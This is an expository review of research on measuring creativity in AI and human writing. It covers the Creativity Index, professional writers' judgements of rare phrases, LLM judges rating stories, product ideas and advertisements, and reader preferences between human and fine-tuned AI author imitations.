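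Suppose the longest matches on the web for the invented ten-word sentence "Once upon a time a brick kept my feet warm" are "once upon a time a" (five words) and "kept my feet warm" (four words).

| Minimum length L | Words in a match | L-uniqueness |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | All except "brick" | 0.1 |
| 5 | "once upon a time a" | 0.5 |
| 6 | None | 1.0 |

Over these three lengths, the index is 0.1 + 0.5 + 1.0 = 1.6. If four nonsense words replaced "kept my feet warm", uniqueness at length 4 would rise to 0.5 and the index to 2.0. The formula measures only novelty, so it rewards nonsense, as did the word test in which random nouns scored highest.

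Lu and colleagues applied the index to published novels, poems and famous speeches, and to text that GPT-3, ChatGPT and three open models wrote from the same opening sentences. They removed web documents that copied or quoted well-known works so that those works would not match themselves. The human texts scored 66.2 per cent higher on average than the models' texts. Training the models on human preferences, the usual way of making them follow instructions, lowered their scores by an average of 30.1 per cent when only exact matches counted. Telling ChatGPT to "be bold and creative" made no significant difference to its score.

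Lu and colleagues also compared human writers. Classic literature scored 21.6 per cent higher than popular fiction for young adults, and *The Hunger Games* scored 35.4 per cent higher than *Twilight*. They suggest that the classics have more complex themes, more inventive techniques and richer language. Some of the classics' advantage may also come from their age, if older books use wording that is now rare on the web.

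Lu and colleagues expected GPT-4's score against RedPajama to be greatly inflated, because the model had learned from private data and from text two years more recent than anything in RedPajama. They therefore used text written by three other models as the reference set instead of web text, and human novels then scored 30.3 per cent higher than GPT-4's. This comparison measures how far a text differs from what other models write, so if models write alike, it will favour people regardless of how well they write.

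The index was also good at detecting machine-written text, including fake news and proofs of theorems, which suggests that it picks up habits of wording. *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* (2025) compared it with several other metrics across creative writing, problem-solving and research ideas, and found that the metrics were inconsistent within and between these fields. One of them, perplexity, measures how improbable a text's wording is. It tended to be higher for machine-written plots and conventional solutions, although a creativity score should be lower for these. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, automatic metrics barely correlated with readers' ratings of stories.

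### What professional writers found in rare phrases

In *Death of the Novel(ty)*, Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested whether rare wording is creative. They took 50 passages of about 400 words from *New Yorker* fiction and had two open models, OLMo and the larger, newer OLMo-2, each write 25 passages from one-sentence summaries of the human ones. The models' training data is public, so the researchers could calculate how improbable each phrase was, given that data.

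The researchers recruited 26 professional writers through leading creative-writing programmes or a freelancing site and asked them to read the passages closely. For each highlighted expression, a writer judged whether it made sense on its own, whether it made sense and flowed naturally in context, and whether it was novel, meaning unusual, surprising or original in that context. An expression counted as creative only if it met all three conditions. The writers made 8,618 annotations of 2,783 expressions, including those from a small follow-up with newer models.

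Rarer expressions were more likely to be judged creative, but rarity was a poor guide to any particular phrase. Each standard deviation of rarity multiplied the odds that a writer would judge an expression creative by about 1.96, which would raise a 5 per cent chance to about 9 per cent. Even so, about 91 per cent of the judgements on the rarest quarter of expressions were that they weren't creative, and for 79 per cent of those expressions, every writer made that judgement. Only about 7 per cent of the annotations called an expression novel, so most expressions would fail whether or not they were rare.

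About a quarter of the expressions that at least one writer judged creative used wording that was less rare than average. One, from a human passage, was "That's the bottom of the heart, where blood gathers." A writer praised it for connecting the act of writing to the body and foreshadowing an emotion, which a search for matching words can't detect.

GPT-5 produced an example of the opposite kind, in which someone said the morning blessings "in a whisper that embarrassed the chairs". The wording was extremely rare, but a writer judged that it did not fit its context. The boundary is a fine one, because the writers' instructions had given a similar image as an example of novelty, in which tables seem to have become heavier since a woman walked in.

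Among phrases that made sense on their own, rarer ones fitted the context less well in the open models' passages but not in the human ones. Each standard deviation increase in rarity lowered the odds that a phrase fitted by about 16 per cent for OLMo and 38 per cent for OLMo-2, and made almost no difference for the *New Yorker* authors. At average rarity, OLMo-2's phrases fitted slightly better than the human ones, but by the fitted curves this advantage disappears when rarity is a little under one standard deviation above average. Rewarding these models for rare phrases might therefore produce more awkward ones.

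In the follow-up, GPT-5 and Claude 4.1, which newer models have since replaced, each wrote five passages. The odds that a writer would judge one of their expressions creative were about half those for a human expression, about the same as for OLMo. The samples were small, and the human authors had all been published in one of the most selective magazines for fiction, so the result is weak evidence of how the models compare with ordinary writers.

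The writers agreed less about novelty than the reported kappa of 0.78 suggests. Saakyan and colleagues used a version of kappa that assumes judges would agree half the time by chance, so 0.78 means agreement on about 89 per cent of pairs of judgements. The researchers avoided the usual kappa because the writers called only about 7 per cent of expressions novel. It would have been roughly 0.15, which means the writers agreed little about which expressions were novel.

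### Asking a model to find the same phrases

This disagreement limits how well any model judge can do. Saakyan and colleagues gave several models a passage, asked them to pick out the novel expressions, and compared the models' choices with the writers'. They report an F1 score, which is high only if a model finds most of the expressions the writers chose and adds few others. A perfect score of 100 would require reproducing every writer's personal choices.

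GPT-5, given some examples in its instructions, scored about 41 at finding phrases the writers admired, compared with 9.6 for phrases picked at random. It scored only about 13.5 at finding phrases that did not fit the context, compared with 2.3 for random picks. Smaller models that the researchers trained on the writers' annotations did worse than the large ones. Model judges were worse at finding phrases the writers thought were wrong than phrases they admired, a serious weakness if open models' rare phrases tend to be awkward.

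Saakyan and colleagues then used GPT-5 to score a separate set of 450 comparisons, in which expert writers chose between a trained writer's imitation of a famous author and a model's imitation. The experts were more likely to prefer the passage in which GPT-5 found more novel expressions per word, with an odds ratio of 1.88 per standard deviation. The Creativity Index also predicted their choices, with an odds ratio of 1.66, but added nothing significant once GPT-5's scores were included. GPT-5's scores were only slightly better predictors, and preferring a passage is not the same as judging it more creative. Each pair also set a person against a model, so if the experts usually preferred the person's writing, any score that tended to be higher for human writing would have predicted their choices.

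GPT-5's count of phrases that didn't fit had no relation to the experts' preferences, but ordinary users comparing passages by two models tended to reject the passage with more such phrases. GPT-5's count of novel phrases had a clear link to the experts' choices and only a borderline one to the users'.

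## Stories, product ideas and advertisements rated by people and by models

Evaluators usually want a model judge to rate a whole story, product idea or advertisement as people would, not just list its good phrases. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* tests whether a model can do this for short fiction by comparing ratings of the same stories from readers, a model judge and several automatic metrics.

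### Two hundred stories

The researchers took 100 stories that people had posted on WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where members write fiction based on one another's ideas. They gave 100 other ideas from the forum to Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3.2, and each model wrote 20 stories of 200 to 500 words. Readers and a model judge, Llama 3.3 70B, then rated the stories from 1 to 5 on novelty, originality, surprise, value, usefulness, effectiveness, elaboration, fluency, flexibility, authenticity and overall creativity.

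The readers were 115 volunteers, including professors, students and people outside universities. Of the 115, 105 were native Italian speakers, and about a fifth had never used a language model. The researchers did not require experience judging fiction, so the readers are best treated as lay judges. They completed 441 evaluations, or about 2.2 per story.

Readers could choose English or Italian. Gemini 3 Pro had translated the human stories into Italian, so readers who chose Italian read a machine's wording. This may have hidden some differences between the two sets, especially in authenticity, which concerns the writer's personal voice.

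| Average rating | People, human stories | People, AI stories | Model judge, human stories | Model judge, AI stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |
| Novelty | 3.03 | 3.18 | 4.20 | 4.90 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |
| Value | 2.90 | 3.08 | 4.65 | 5.00 |
| Elaboration | 3.17 | 3.54 | 4.86 | 5.00 |
| Authenticity | 3.27 | 3.50 | 4.42 | 4.97 |

People rated the two sets of stories similarly. Only elaboration and authenticity differed by a statistically significant amount, both in favour of AI, and the authenticity difference is weak enough that it could be due to chance, given eleven comparisons. The model judge preferred the AI stories on all eleven dimensions. On six of them, including creativity, it gave every AI story 5 out of 5, so those scores could not be used to rank the five models that wrote the stories.

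The researchers call this a self-preference bias, but Llama wrote none of the stories, so "a general preference for AI writing" is more accurate. Llama rated the AI stories 0.70 higher for novelty, compared with 0.15 for people. For overall creativity, the gaps were similar, at 0.10 for Llama and 0.11 for people, but only Llama's was statistically significant because its ratings hardly varied. A scale with more room at the top might have revealed a larger gap.

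### Agreement on individual stories

The researchers also checked whether the judge and the readers ranked the 100 human stories in a similar order. Kendall's coefficient was 0.31 for elaboration, 0.23 for creativity and 0.01 for surprise, so the two rankings for surprise were almost unrelated.

Some of this disagreement comes from the readers. An average of two or three ratings is noisy, and the study does not report how well the readers agreed. If any two readers' ratings correlated at 0.2, an average of 2.2 ratings would have a reliability of about 0.35 by the Spearman–Brown formula, which Amabile used for her panels. Even a perfect judge would then correlate with these averages at only about 0.6, or about 0.4 on Kendall's tau. On that assumption, 0.23 for creativity is a modest success, but 0.01 for surprise is still a failure.

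The judge's marks also seemed to reflect a different idea of creativity from people's. People's creativity ratings correlated most strongly with their ratings for novelty, originality, surprise, value, effectiveness and authenticity, which include the main criteria in Boden's definition and the standard one. The judge's creativity marks correlated most strongly with its marks for elaboration (richness of detail), and did not correlate with its marks for surprise or usefulness. The researchers suggest that the judge responds to surface properties of the text, since detail is easier to detect than a new idea.

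This explanation is plausible, but two features of the study weaken the evidence for it. The judge gave almost every story full marks for creativity, so the correlations depend on the few that didn't get them. Also, each reader rated a story on all eleven dimensions together, so a reader who enjoyed it may have raised every rating, whereas the judge rated each dimension in a separate conversation. The researchers chose this method for the judge because, in early tests, the model's marks rose and fell together when it gave all eleven at once. If readers too had rated one dimension at a time, their ratings might have been less closely related.

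The researchers acknowledge that they used only one judge and one kind of writing. The judge, Llama 3.3, is also older than the models that wrote the stories, and a newer one might have been more discriminating.

### Perplexity and other automatic metrics

Perplexity is the usual automatic measure of surprise. A language model assigns a probability to each token (a word or part of a word), given the text before it. For a text of N tokens,

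perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N)

If a model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, its perplexity is 4. On average, it was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens each time.

Low probability isn't the same as surprise in Boden's sense, since a spelling mistake is improbable and a writer can reveal an unexpected murderer in very ordinary words. Readers in the story study tended to give slightly lower ratings to stories with higher perplexity, meaning wording that a language model found less predictable. The correlations were −0.23 for effectiveness and −0.21 for elaboration. When the researchers calculated perplexity with the judge's own model, it correlated negatively with all eleven of the judge's marks, most strongly with novelty and originality.

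Other metrics did no better. The Creativity Index, which measures how much of a text's wording is absent from the web, had a correlation of 0.07 with readers' creativity ratings and at most 0.11 with their ratings on the other ten dimensions. The highest correlation for any metric was 0.29, between elaboration and the repetitiveness of a story's grammar. Length may explain this, because longer stories have more room for detail and for repeated sentence patterns.

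*Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* tested whether four measures could tell a more creative set from a less creative one, using one pair of sets from each of three fields. The table gives the average for the more creative set first.

| Measure | Film plots by people / by models | Unconventional / conventional solutions to practical problems | Accepted / rejected research papers |
|---|---|---|---|
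| Creativity Index | 0.72 / 0.53 | 0.76 / 0.75 | 0.71 / 0.71 |
| Perplexity | 7.03 / 7.36 | 13.98 / 14.11 | 8.62 / 8.50 |
| Texts with a common grammatical pattern (lower suggests more creative) | 77.3% / 96.7% | 38.7% / 31.9% | 54.6% / 63.2% |
| Model judge | 2.69 / 2.02 | 3.02 / 2.60 | 2.84 / 2.85 |

Perplexity barely distinguished the sets in any field. The Creativity Index worked only for film plots, and even there the result depended on the minimum match length. On one reference set, human plots led by 0.22 when only matches of five words or more counted, but by 0.09 when the index was averaged over minimum lengths from five to eleven words. The grammatical measure detected that models often marked a plot twist with a phrase such as "her life takes a turn when she meets" someone.

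The labels in this comparison are questionable because the researchers counted every human plot as creative and every machine plot as uncreative, based on earlier findings that machine plots were less varied and worse paced. A metric could therefore do well on film plots by recognising machine writing, without measuring creativity. When annotators compared 30 random pairs from each field, they agreed with the labels 73 per cent of the time.

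The model judge in this study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, preferred the human plots, whereas Llama had preferred the AI stories. The texts, instructions and judges all differed, so it is unclear which difference reversed the result. The researchers tried several judges and reported the one that performed best. Its verdicts on the same text agreed across three runs only about 40 per cent of the time, and asking whether a solution was "unconventional" instead of "conventional" produced contradictory verdicts in about a fifth of cases.

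### Cues for product ideas

People who judge a product's creativity may consider more than the idea itself. In 2016 Jeffrey Loewenstein and Jennifer Mueller published a list of 26 cues that people treat as signs of creativity. Some are features of the product, such as rarity, ease of use and joy, while others come from its social context, such as a well-known brand, fashionability and social approval. Loewenstein and Mueller argued that culture affects which cues count, and found that people in China accepted a wider range of them than people in the United States. If so, panels in Shanghai and Chicago could rate the same product differently even if they agreed on every fact about it.

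Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Why Large Language Models and Humans Converge and Diverge in Evaluating Creativity*, asked six models, mostly small and inexpensive ones, to rate from 1 to 7 how important various cues are to a product's creativity. On average, the models gave 6.77 to "paradigm shift" and 6.59 to "breakthrough", but only 3.35 to feasibility, 2.86 to social approval and 1.70 to a name brand. Surprise got 4.59, the lowest rating of the eight cues related to novelty. Overall, the models' ratings strongly favored novelty, which is only half of the standard definition of creativity.

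Lyu and colleagues report that the models used 17 of the 26 cues, whereas people in the earlier research used all of them. They counted a cue if its whole 95 per cent confidence interval lay above the middle of the scale, but by that rule their figures support only 11. The other six, which include surprise and credibility, have averages above the middle but intervals that extend below it. The range of cues also varies between cultures, so a short list may be closer to some people's idea of creativity than to others'.

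A model's answers to a questionnaire may not match how it judges real ideas, so the researchers also tested its judgements. Three trained people and the six models rated the creativity of 1,103 ideas for solving workplace problems and saving water. The models' average ratings correlated with the people's at 0.50. The correlation was highest for GPT-4.1 mini, at 0.52, and lowest for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, at 0.41. The models that rated more cues as important agreed better with people, but six models are too few to show that this was the reason.

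In a final experiment, 1,195 people each rated one of 15 products from the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. Some read only a description of the product, and others also read a sentence about its brand, market or reputation. The extra sentence raised people's creativity ratings by 0.18 points on average and the models' by 0.01. Sentences about fashionability raised people's ratings by 0.33, and those about a prestigious brand by 0.29. People and models responded similarly to sentences about social approval and credibility.

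A judge who applies the standard definition of creativity should ignore the brand, because a famous name makes a product neither newer nor more useful. Reputation is harder to exclude on Csikszentmihalyi's view, in which a product becomes creative when a field accepts it. Lyu and colleagues suggest using models to screen research proposals, where the applicant's status should not matter, and adding human judges when a company needs to know how a market will receive a product.

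### Advertisements without a rubric

*Creativity Benchmark* (Bhat, Browne and Bingemann, 2025) compared advertising ideas from 16 models. The models wrote short insights, campaign ideas and "wild ideas" for 100 brands, including Nike, IKEA and UNICEF. The researchers, from the company Springboards.ai, worked with industry associations to recruit 678 people, nearly all of them practitioners in advertising, marketing or strategy. The participants made 11,012 comparisons, each time choosing the better of two anonymous responses without a definition of creativity or a rubric.

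Bhat and colleagues turned these choices into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each competitor a strength θ such that

probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_A − θ_B))

The strongest model, DeepSeek Chat, had a θ of 0.18 and the weakest had −0.27. The difference of 0.45 means practitioners would prefer the strongest to the weakest about 61 per cent of the time. Practitioners in Britain and Australia tended to favour DeepSeek Chat, and those in the United States favoured OpenAI's o3.

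Three model judges then compared the same pairs under three sets of instructions. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, and a preference counted only if it was the same both times. The correlations between the judges' rankings of the 16 models and the practitioners' rankings ranged from 0.04 to 0.63, depending on the judge, the instructions and the task, with a median of 0.33. With only 16 models, a correlation below about 0.5 could plausibly be due to chance, and only five of the 27 correlations reached that level.

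The instructions had unpredictable effects. One set, designed for judging creative writing, mentioned characters, plot and atmosphere, which a campaign idea of under 50 words is unlikely to have. Yet it produced the best agreement on wild ideas, at 0.63 with Claude 4 Sonnet as judge. On ordinary campaign ideas, Claude's agreement with practitioners was only 0.24 with the same instructions, compared with 0.48 with instructions based on an agency's creative brief.

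Bhat and colleagues conclude that model judges cannot replace practitioners. Their results support this when the task is ranking models, but the paper does not report how often two practitioners agreed when shown the same pair. The ranked models are so close that another panel of practitioners might also produce a rather different ranking.

The researchers also gave the 16 models general creativity tasks, such as finding uses for a bicycle inner tube, and had GPT-4o mark the answers. Correlations between the models' originality marks and the practitioners' ranking ranged from 0.13 to 0.33. This may mean that general creativity tests are poor predictors of creativity in advertising, or that GPT-4o judged originality differently from the practitioners.

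### The case for automation

Model judges do better on short answers with large differences between them. In *Do LLMs Agree on the Creativity Evaluation of Alternative Uses?*, Al Rabeyah, Góes and colleagues had four models write 300 uses for objects such as a fork and a cotton swab. They asked for common uses in some prompts and creative ones in others, and in a third set they pressed for better answers with lines such as "This is your last chance." The models then rated all the uses. Their ratings agreed closely, and no model favoured its own answers.

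This is good evidence against self-preference, but every answer came from a model, so the experiment could not detect a preference for AI writing over human writing. The experiment also defined correctness by the prompt that had produced each answer, not by anyone's rating. Telling "apply makeup" from "miniature swab mop for dollhouses" is also easier than ranking two competent stories.

Tan, Choy and colleagues (2026) checked their method against people in *Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks*. They measure variety and success separately. To measure variety, they have a model suggest ten possible next steps in solving a problem, and a program groups those that mean the same thing. The score, called semantic entropy, is −Σ p ln p, where p is each group's share of the probability. If the ten suggestions are equally likely, the score is 0 when all mean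 the same, 1.61 when they form five equal groups, and 2.30 when all differ.

The test problems included MacGyver tasks, which require using everyday objects for unusual purposes. When three annotators chose which of two models had the broader range of ideas, semantic entropy agreed with their majority choices at a kappa of 0.56, compared with 0.49 for the distance between embeddings. Variety was still a poor guide to success. Vicuna 7B, a small, old model, scored higher for variety than GPT-4o (2.19 compared with 2.08), but almost none of its solutions would have worked.

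To measure success, Tan and colleagues had three copies of GPT-4o, each with a different role, discuss each answer. The copies stored their comments and looked up only the relevant ones, which used more than 60 per cent less computation than an earlier discussion method. Their yes-or-no verdicts on whether a MacGyver solution was feasible, safe and effective matched the majority vote of five students 84.7 per cent of the time. Individual students matched it 80 to 84.7 per cent of the time, even though their own votes counted towards it.

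For comparison with that figure, someone who always gave the more common verdict on each criterion would have been right about 73 per cent of the time, because the students judged 52 per cent of solutions feasible, 90 per cent safe and 22 per cent effective. GPT-4o without the discussion scored lower, between 65 and 67 per cent. The discussion method also did well on stories, matching the majority of three students 83 per cent of the time. However, it judged coherence, emotional realism and whether the plot reached a set ending. These are tests of value, so the result is little evidence of whether a model can recognise an original story.

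### When a model judge can stand in for people

A reasonable test of a model judge is whether it agrees with a panel as well as one more person would. The data Lyu and colleagues report on their three trained raters give an estimated correlation of about 0.45 between any two of them, and about 0.57 between a fourth similar rater and the panel's average. The best model reached 0.52, slightly below that fourth rater, and the worst reached 0.41. The "moderate" agreement between models and people is partly due to the moderate agreement among people.

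A model judge can also be a better substitute for a group of raters than another person would be, at least for short solutions to practical problems. In Tan and colleagues' study, five students ranked 30 MacGyver solutions by novelty, and the correlations between pairs of students averaged about 0.49. A sixth student's ranking would correlate with the group's average ranking at about 0.64, while the model judge's correlated at 0.80.

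Passing the test justifies using a model as one rater among several, but discarding work based on its scores alone is riskier. Suppose a company discards the lower half of a thousand ideas using a model whose scores correlate at 0.5 with those of the company's panel. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the company will lose about a third of the ideas that the panel would have put in its top half. It could keep more of them by discarding only the bottom fifth, but people would then have to read 800 ideas.

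Averaging ratings from different people cancels out some of their errors, but averaging repeated runs of one model does not remove its preferences, such as for detail or for AI writing. Evaluators who want to compare human and AI work therefore need human ratings of that kind of work, at least to find out which way their model judge is biased.

Llama's marks for creativity and elaboration would also be no use as a reward for training a story-writing model, because every AI story already has 5 out of 5 on both. Readers saw room for improvement, giving the same stories 3.27 for creativity and 3.54 for elaboration.

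## Literary excerpts and stories: trained writers, general readers, and readers told who the author is

Human ratings of AI writing depend heavily on who gives them. Kaufman and colleagues found that poets and students disagreed about amateur science-fiction poems, and trained and untrained readers disagree about AI prose in much the same way. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) had both kinds of reader choose between passages by people and by language models without knowing which were which. Their interest was legal. American courts deciding whether companies may train models on copyrighted books consider whether the models' output competes with the originals, which it can do only if people want to read it.

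### Imitating fifty authors

The researchers recruited 28 writers from leading American creative-writing programmes, nearly all of whom had or were working towards a Master of Fine Arts degree. The task was to write up to 450 words in the style of one of 50 well-known authors, including Ernest Hemingway, Virginia Woolf, Han Kang and Sally Rooney. The writers received 20 sample passages, a description of the author's style and a detailed account of what the new passage should contain, based on a real passage by that author. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which newer models have since replaced, received the same instructions.

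For 30 living authors, the researchers also tried fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on a narrow set of texts. They bought each author's complete works, cut them into passages of 250 to 650 words and had GPT-4o describe what happens in each. They then trained a separate copy of GPT-4o for each author to turn the descriptions back into passages. They left the passages on which they had based the writing task out of the training material.

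Readers saw a human passage and an AI passage side by side. For quality, they chose the one that was better written overall. For stylistic fidelity, they also saw the author's original and chose the passage that better captured its voice. The 28 writers were the trained readers, but they never judged their own work. The general readers were 516 people with college degrees, recruited through Prolific. Three trained readers and about 20 general readers answered each question about each pair.

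In the table, an odds ratio above 1 favours AI, and the percentage in brackets shows roughly how often readers chose the AI passage.

| | Trained readers | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted models, quality | 0.13 (27%) | 1.82 (57%) |
| Prompted models, fidelity | 0.16 (29%) | 1.06 (51%) |
| Fine-tuned models, quality | 1.87 (58%) | 5.42 (70%) |
| Fine-tuned models, fidelity | 8.16 (74%) | 16.65 (80%) |

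The odds ratios make the preferences look stronger than they were. Each one divides the odds of choosing the AI passage by the odds of choosing the human passage. With only two options, these odds are inverses, so the ratio is the square of the odds for AI. If readers choose AI 74 times in 100, the odds are 74/26, or 2.85, and the ratio is about 8.1. Chakrabarty and colleagues describe the trained readers' ratio of 0.13 as a roughly eightfold preference for human writing, but it means they chose the human passage a little less than three times in four.

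With prompted models, trained readers clearly preferred the human passages, while general readers thought the AI passages slightly better written. After the models were fine-tuned, trained readers preferred the AI passages, though only modestly on quality. The odds ratio for quality was 1.87 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.16 to 3.02), and that interval corresponds to choosing AI between about 52 and 63 per cent of the time.

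Fine-tuned models also beat the human writers on quality for 28 of the 30 authors, and the amount an author had published made little difference. This result mostly reflects general readers' preferences, because the researchers pooled the two groups and general readers made 21 of every 24 judgements.

Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, reported a follow-up with the same 28 writers and 131 general readers. The writers preferred the human passages 82.7 per cent of the time when the models were prompted, but preferred the AI passages 62 per cent of the time after fine-tuning. The odds ratios in the earlier paper imply about 73 and 58 per cent. Both papers found preferences in the same direction, but their size seems to depend on how the researchers count the choices.

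### What put the trained readers off

The researchers ran every passage through Pangram, an AI-writing detector. It flagged 97 per cent of the prompted models' passages, 3 per cent of the fine-tuned models' and none of the human ones. Before the models were fine-tuned, trained readers tended to reject passages with high Pangram scores, while general readers minded them far less.

A rise in the Pangram score from 0 to 1 multiplied the odds of a trained reader choosing a passage on quality by about 0.13, the same odds ratio as for prompted AI against human writing. Pangram separated the two kinds of passage almost perfectly, so its score was nearly equivalent to a label for whether a prompted model wrote the passage. The result therefore doesn't show that trained readers noticed the same things as the program.

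A mediation analysis is more informative. It estimates how much of an effect runs through an intermediate cause, in this case measurable features of the prose. The density of clichés accounted for 16.4 per cent of the link between Pangram's score and the trained readers' choices. Three features together accounted for 25.4 per cent, so about three-quarters of the readers' dislike seems to remain unexplained. After fine-tuning, the share for clichés fell to 1.3 per cent, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The original estimate for clichés is itself uncertain, because a passage with many clichés may have other faults that readers dislike.

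Everyone had to justify each choice in a few sentences, and these reasons help with the rest. According to Chakrabarty and Dhillon, general readers mostly praised flow, organisation and clarity, and often said a passage was easier to follow. When a passage moved them, they said so without analysing how. Trained readers discussed narrative voice, the characters' inner lives, imagery and syntax, and whether these served the meaning of the piece.

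Over-explanation may be another cause. 404 Media's *AI Fiction Is Easy to Detect Because It's Stupid and Bad* describes research at the University of Maryland and Google DeepMind on more than 50,000 AI-generated stories. These stories tended to spell out their themes and follow a single tidy plot, while human stories were more morally ambiguous and handled time in more complex ways. The passages here were only 450 words long and the instructions fixed their content, so plot can't have mattered much, but spelling out the theme could have. General readers may see the same habit as clarity.

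Fine-tuning removed most of the penalty, so the trained readers were probably objecting to the usual style of chatbots rather than to something inherent in machine writing. But the comparison was uneven after fine-tuning, because each model had trained on almost everything its author had published, while the human writers had 20 sample passages and whatever they already knew of the author.

### Why general readers agreed so little

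Trained readers agreed with one another much more than general readers did. For quality, kappa was 0.41 among trained readers and 0.08 among general readers when the AI passages came from prompted models, and 0.67 and 0.12 when they came from fine-tuned models. At a kappa of 0.08, two general readers shown the same pair chose the same passage about 55 per cent of the time, compared with about 51 per cent expected by chance.

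Chakrabarty and colleagues expected this, because they think ordinary readers' judgements of literature reflect diverse tastes. Another explanation is that many of the judgements were careless. The researchers excluded people who used AI to write their reasons or spent less than 30 seconds on a comparison. But most people need about four minutes to read two 450-word passages, so someone who skimmed both in a minute would have passed the time check.

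Carelessness can't be the whole explanation, because people choosing at random would have picked the AI passages half the time, and the general readers favoured them on quality by a margin too large to be chance. In a blind *New York Times* quiz that Chakrabarty and colleagues cite, 54 per cent of more than 86,000 readers also preferred the AI text, although people who take a newspaper quiz are not a representative sample.

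Many weakly agreeing readers can also produce a fairly stable verdict. If kappa is treated as the average correlation between readers, Amabile's reliability formula gives 0.62 for the 19 general readers who judged each prompted pair and 0.68 for the three trained readers. The general readers as a group therefore had a taste of their own, though individual differences partly hid it. Showing the same people the same pairs a month later would help separate taste from carelessness, since a reader with a settled taste should usually choose the same way again.

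The trained readers' high agreement may partly reflect a shared education. They came from a small group of similar programmes, and Chakrabarty and Dhillon quote the critic Mark McGurl on how much such programmes have shaped American ideas of good writing. Their agreement was also about particular passages, not about AI in general. When the AI passages came from fine-tuned models, the trained readers usually agreed on which passage in a pair was better, but they preferred the human passage in roughly four pairs out of ten.

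### "Better written" and "more creative"

Neither question in this experiment was directly about creativity. Stylistic fidelity is a kind of relevance, because the task was to sound like a particular author. If novelty is judged against that author's work, fidelity conflicts with it, since the most faithful passage would be one the author had already published. Quality is a kind of value, and a reader could choose the better-written passage in every pair without considering whether anything in it was new.

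Chakrabarty and colleagues argue that the task still required originality, because the writers had to choose their own words, syntax and framing within the given limits. They also checked the fine-tuned models for copying and found little overlap with the original passages. The ROUGE-L scores were 0.16 to 0.23, where identical texts would score 1. ROUGE-L is based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, allowing gaps. Under the standard definition, a passage with new wording that readers judge well written has a fair claim to be creative. But the instructions supplied both the content and the style, which left little room for originality. In Boden's terms, the passages explored a style that somebody else had invented.

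There is weak evidence that novelty influenced the trained readers' choices. Saakyan and colleagues linked preference to GPT-5's count of novel expressions in 450 expert comparisons. Those comparisons appear to come from this experiment, which had three trained readers for each of its 150 prompted pairs.

Other researchers have asked about novelty directly. Appel, Malecki and colleagues gave 380 readers one story each, drawn from 100 by people and 100 by ChatGPT, without naming the author. The readers found the two sets equally novel and equally enjoyable, but were less absorbed in the AI stories. In *How Creative is AI writing?*, Asano and Bastos had 58 people with creative-writing backgrounds rank endings to Japanese stories separately for quality and originality. If judges are asked only which text is better, researchers can't tell whether they chose it for its quality or its originality.

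### Why earlier comparisons contradicted one another

By 2024, researchers had reached apparently incompatible conclusions about AI fiction and poetry. Some found that ordinary readers preferred AI poems to Shakespeare's, and others that critics overwhelmingly preferred human stories. *The Reader is the Metric* (Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno, 2025) re-analyses five sets of ratings, covering 1,471 texts and 101 readers, to find out why. For four of the sets, it reports how often readers preferred AI texts.

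| Human texts | AI texts | Readers | Preferred AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film synopses by average writers | A small fine-tuned model, BART | Business students | 58% |
| Five stories by writing students | 12 language models | Literature students | 23% |
| Synopses by the novelist Patricio Pron | GPT-4 | Critics | 13% |
| Stories from *The New Yorker* | GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 | Critics and professional writers | 2% |

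The weakest model in the table got the best result, so model strength can't explain the pattern. Marco and colleagues attribute it to the readers. They measured 17 features of each text, including sentence length, reading difficulty, range of vocabulary, changes in emotional tone and how predictable the wording was to a language model. For each reader, they trained a program to use differences in these features to predict which of two texts the reader had scored higher. They then grouped readers whose programs relied most on similar features.

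The grouping program had no information about who was an expert, but it still sorted readers into two groups, one mainly of lay readers and the other mainly of experts. In the lay group, sentence structure, vocabulary and readability best predicted preferences, and readers seemed to like prose that was elaborate but still easy to read. In the expert group, range of themes, sentence rhythm, rhetorical variety and emotional tone mattered more, and the favoured texts were less uniformly positive. Literature students were split between the groups. These results fit the reasons that readers gave Chakrabarty and Dhillon.

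The readers in the table also read different texts, which weakens the argument. The business students compared a model with average writers, whereas the critics compared models with Pron and with authors published in *The New Yorker*. If AI and human texts in one set differ mainly in emotional tone, tone will help predict almost any reader's choices in that set, expert or not. Some of the apparent difference between the two groups of readers may therefore come from the texts. Marco and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't establish causes. Chakrabarty and colleagues' experiment is better evidence that the kind of reader matters, because both kinds judged the same pairs.

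Predictability, the feature closest to novelty, had about the same importance for both groups. Originality was also the common ground between experts and non-experts in the 1996 study of student art. However, importance shows only that a feature helps to predict choices, so predictability could be equally important to both groups even if one liked unpredictable wording and the other disliked it.

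### Readers told who the author is

All these comparisons were meant to hide authorship from readers, but outside experiments, readers usually know or assume something about the author. Deena Skolnick Weisberg and Sydney Sears of Villanova University varied that information in a 2026 study in *Judgment and Decision Making*. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI-Generated Stories Beat Human-Written Ones on Quality Ratings, Study Finds*, each of 1,682 adults read one of six short stories, three by human authors and three by ChatGPT on comparable themes. The researchers told each reader either that a person had written the story or that an AI system had, and this was sometimes false.

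Readers' ratings depended on both who wrote a story and who they were told wrote it. Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line with readers' tastes* (2026) reports that readers rated the AI stories 6 per cent higher for quality and 8 per cent higher for engagement, and that believing a person had written them added another 3 per cent. AI stories labelled as human received the highest ratings, according to a statement by the journal's publisher in The Star's *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI* (2026). If the two effects on quality add up, a correctly labelled AI story would score about 3 per cent higher than a correctly labelled human one.

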